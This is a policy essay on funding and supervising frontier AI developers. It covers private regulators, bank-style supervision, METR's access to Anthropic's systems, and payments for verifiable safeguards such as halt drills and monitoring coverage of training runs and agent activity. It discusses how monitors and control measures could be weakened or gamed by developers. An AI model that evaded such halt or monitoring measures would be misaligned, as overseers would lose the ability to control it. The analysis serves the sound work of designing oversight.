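A government that lacks the staff to inspect frontier developers could license others to do it. Hadfield proposes a market in regulation. The government would set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would have to hire one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, proposes a voluntary version. Licensed private bodies would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

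Private bodies could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and could revise their tests faster than a legislature can revise a statute. Ball's version also offers developers something they value without spending public money. But developers would choose their own verifier, and a lenient one is cheaper to satisfy. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it would first have to notice the leniency. That would be easy if lenient verifiers' clients had visibly worse accidents, but catastrophes may be so rare that lenient and strict verifiers could both have perfect records for decades.

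Continuous supervision relies less on any single measure. Some bank supervisors work inside the largest banks and see problems as they develop, rather than waiting for an annual report. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues for supervising AI companies this way, with officials who have continuing access to confidential information.

Anthropic has begun a voluntary form of outside verification. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. It also gave them company computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can redact non-public information.

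Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority beyond what Anthropic could revoke. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

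The strongest objection is that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which a bank cannot ask to leave. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports three times in 2026, which suggests it is not simply a friendly reviewer. Its work is better seen as a trial of what official supervisors might do than as a replacement for them.

METR's work also suggests that comparisons between companies are possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Ofgem could set a benchmark at the level of the best quarter of its electricity distributors, but the best quarter of four AI developers is one company, which would know that it was setting its own standard.

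Supervision does not fit easily with RIIO, which relies on stating in advance what each result will earn. A supervisor may decide that a developer's approach is careless without having a measurement to support that judgment. An AI regulator could offer discretionary rewards, as Ofgem did for reducing electricity losses, and base them on its supervisors' advice, but developers would put effort into impressing the supervisors.

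### Paying for narrow outputs

A regulator can measure how well some safeguards against catastrophe work, even if it can't measure the risk of catastrophe itself. Safeguards operate many times a day, so inspectors can estimate their failure rates, as engineers do for transformers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An inspector could test this by ordering a halt without warning and timing it. If the system failed in five of 1,000 such drills, the regulator would have a failure rate of 0.5% to compare with the following year's rate and with those of other developers.

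Sampling would work for monitoring too. An inspector could pick 300 training runs at random and check that each has a complete monitoring record. If the developer had monitored fewer than 99% of its runs, the chance that all 300 would have complete records would be below 5%. The inspector would need a full list of runs to pick from, but could check the developer's list against records of the chips and electricity the developer used.

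| Output | How an inspector could check it | How a developer could meet it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a model within a set time | Unannounced drills | Leave its riskiest systems outside the scheme |
| Monitoring nearly all training and internal use | Random samples, checked against computing records | Use a cheap monitor that misses most problems |
| Reporting incidents on time | Compare internal messages with the date of the report | Take longer to decide that something was an incident |
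| Giving outside evaluators access | Ask the evaluators | Offer access to less important systems |
| Publishing tests that others can repeat | Have another laboratory repeat them | Publish only the tests that its models pass |

A regulator could base the price of most of these on the cost of providing them, using figures such as OpenAI's 20% for monitoring. It could pay an agreed sum and take the money back if the developer did not deliver, as Ofgem does with price control deliverables. The payments would produce real safeguards and, over time, the records needed for more ambitious targets later. Publishing repeatable tests is probably the best value on the list, because other developers and outside scientists could use them too.

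The main objection, shown in the last column of the table, is that payments would lead developers to focus on whatever the regulator counted. Suppose one developer monitors 90% of its agents' activity with a weak monitor that catches 20% of serious problems, and another monitors 50% with a better one that catches 60%. The first catches 18% of all serious problems and the second catches 30%, but a payment for coverage would give more to the first. The regulator could also test how many planted problems each monitor finds, but developers would then tune their monitors to the kinds of problems inspectors plant.

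If developers moved their best safety researchers from open-ended work on loss of control to improving their scores on drills, nobody could list the discoveries they missed as a result. Gas distributors did something similar when they started with the pipes that were cheap to replace, but everyone still knew where the expensive ones were.

How much this matters depends on the size of the payments. Economists who study jobs in which only some tasks can be measured generally advise weak incentives for those tasks. A payment that only covers the cost of a safeguard gives a developer little reason to neglect other work, but also little reason to do more than the minimum.

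If a regulator can verify a safeguard, a government might as well make it compulsory, as Britain already does with safety on the energy networks. For example, if an inspector can check that a developer can halt its models within a minute, the government can require this by law and fine any developer that fails. Public money would do more good where the government cannot specify the requirement in advance, which includes most research into how to keep more capable models under control.
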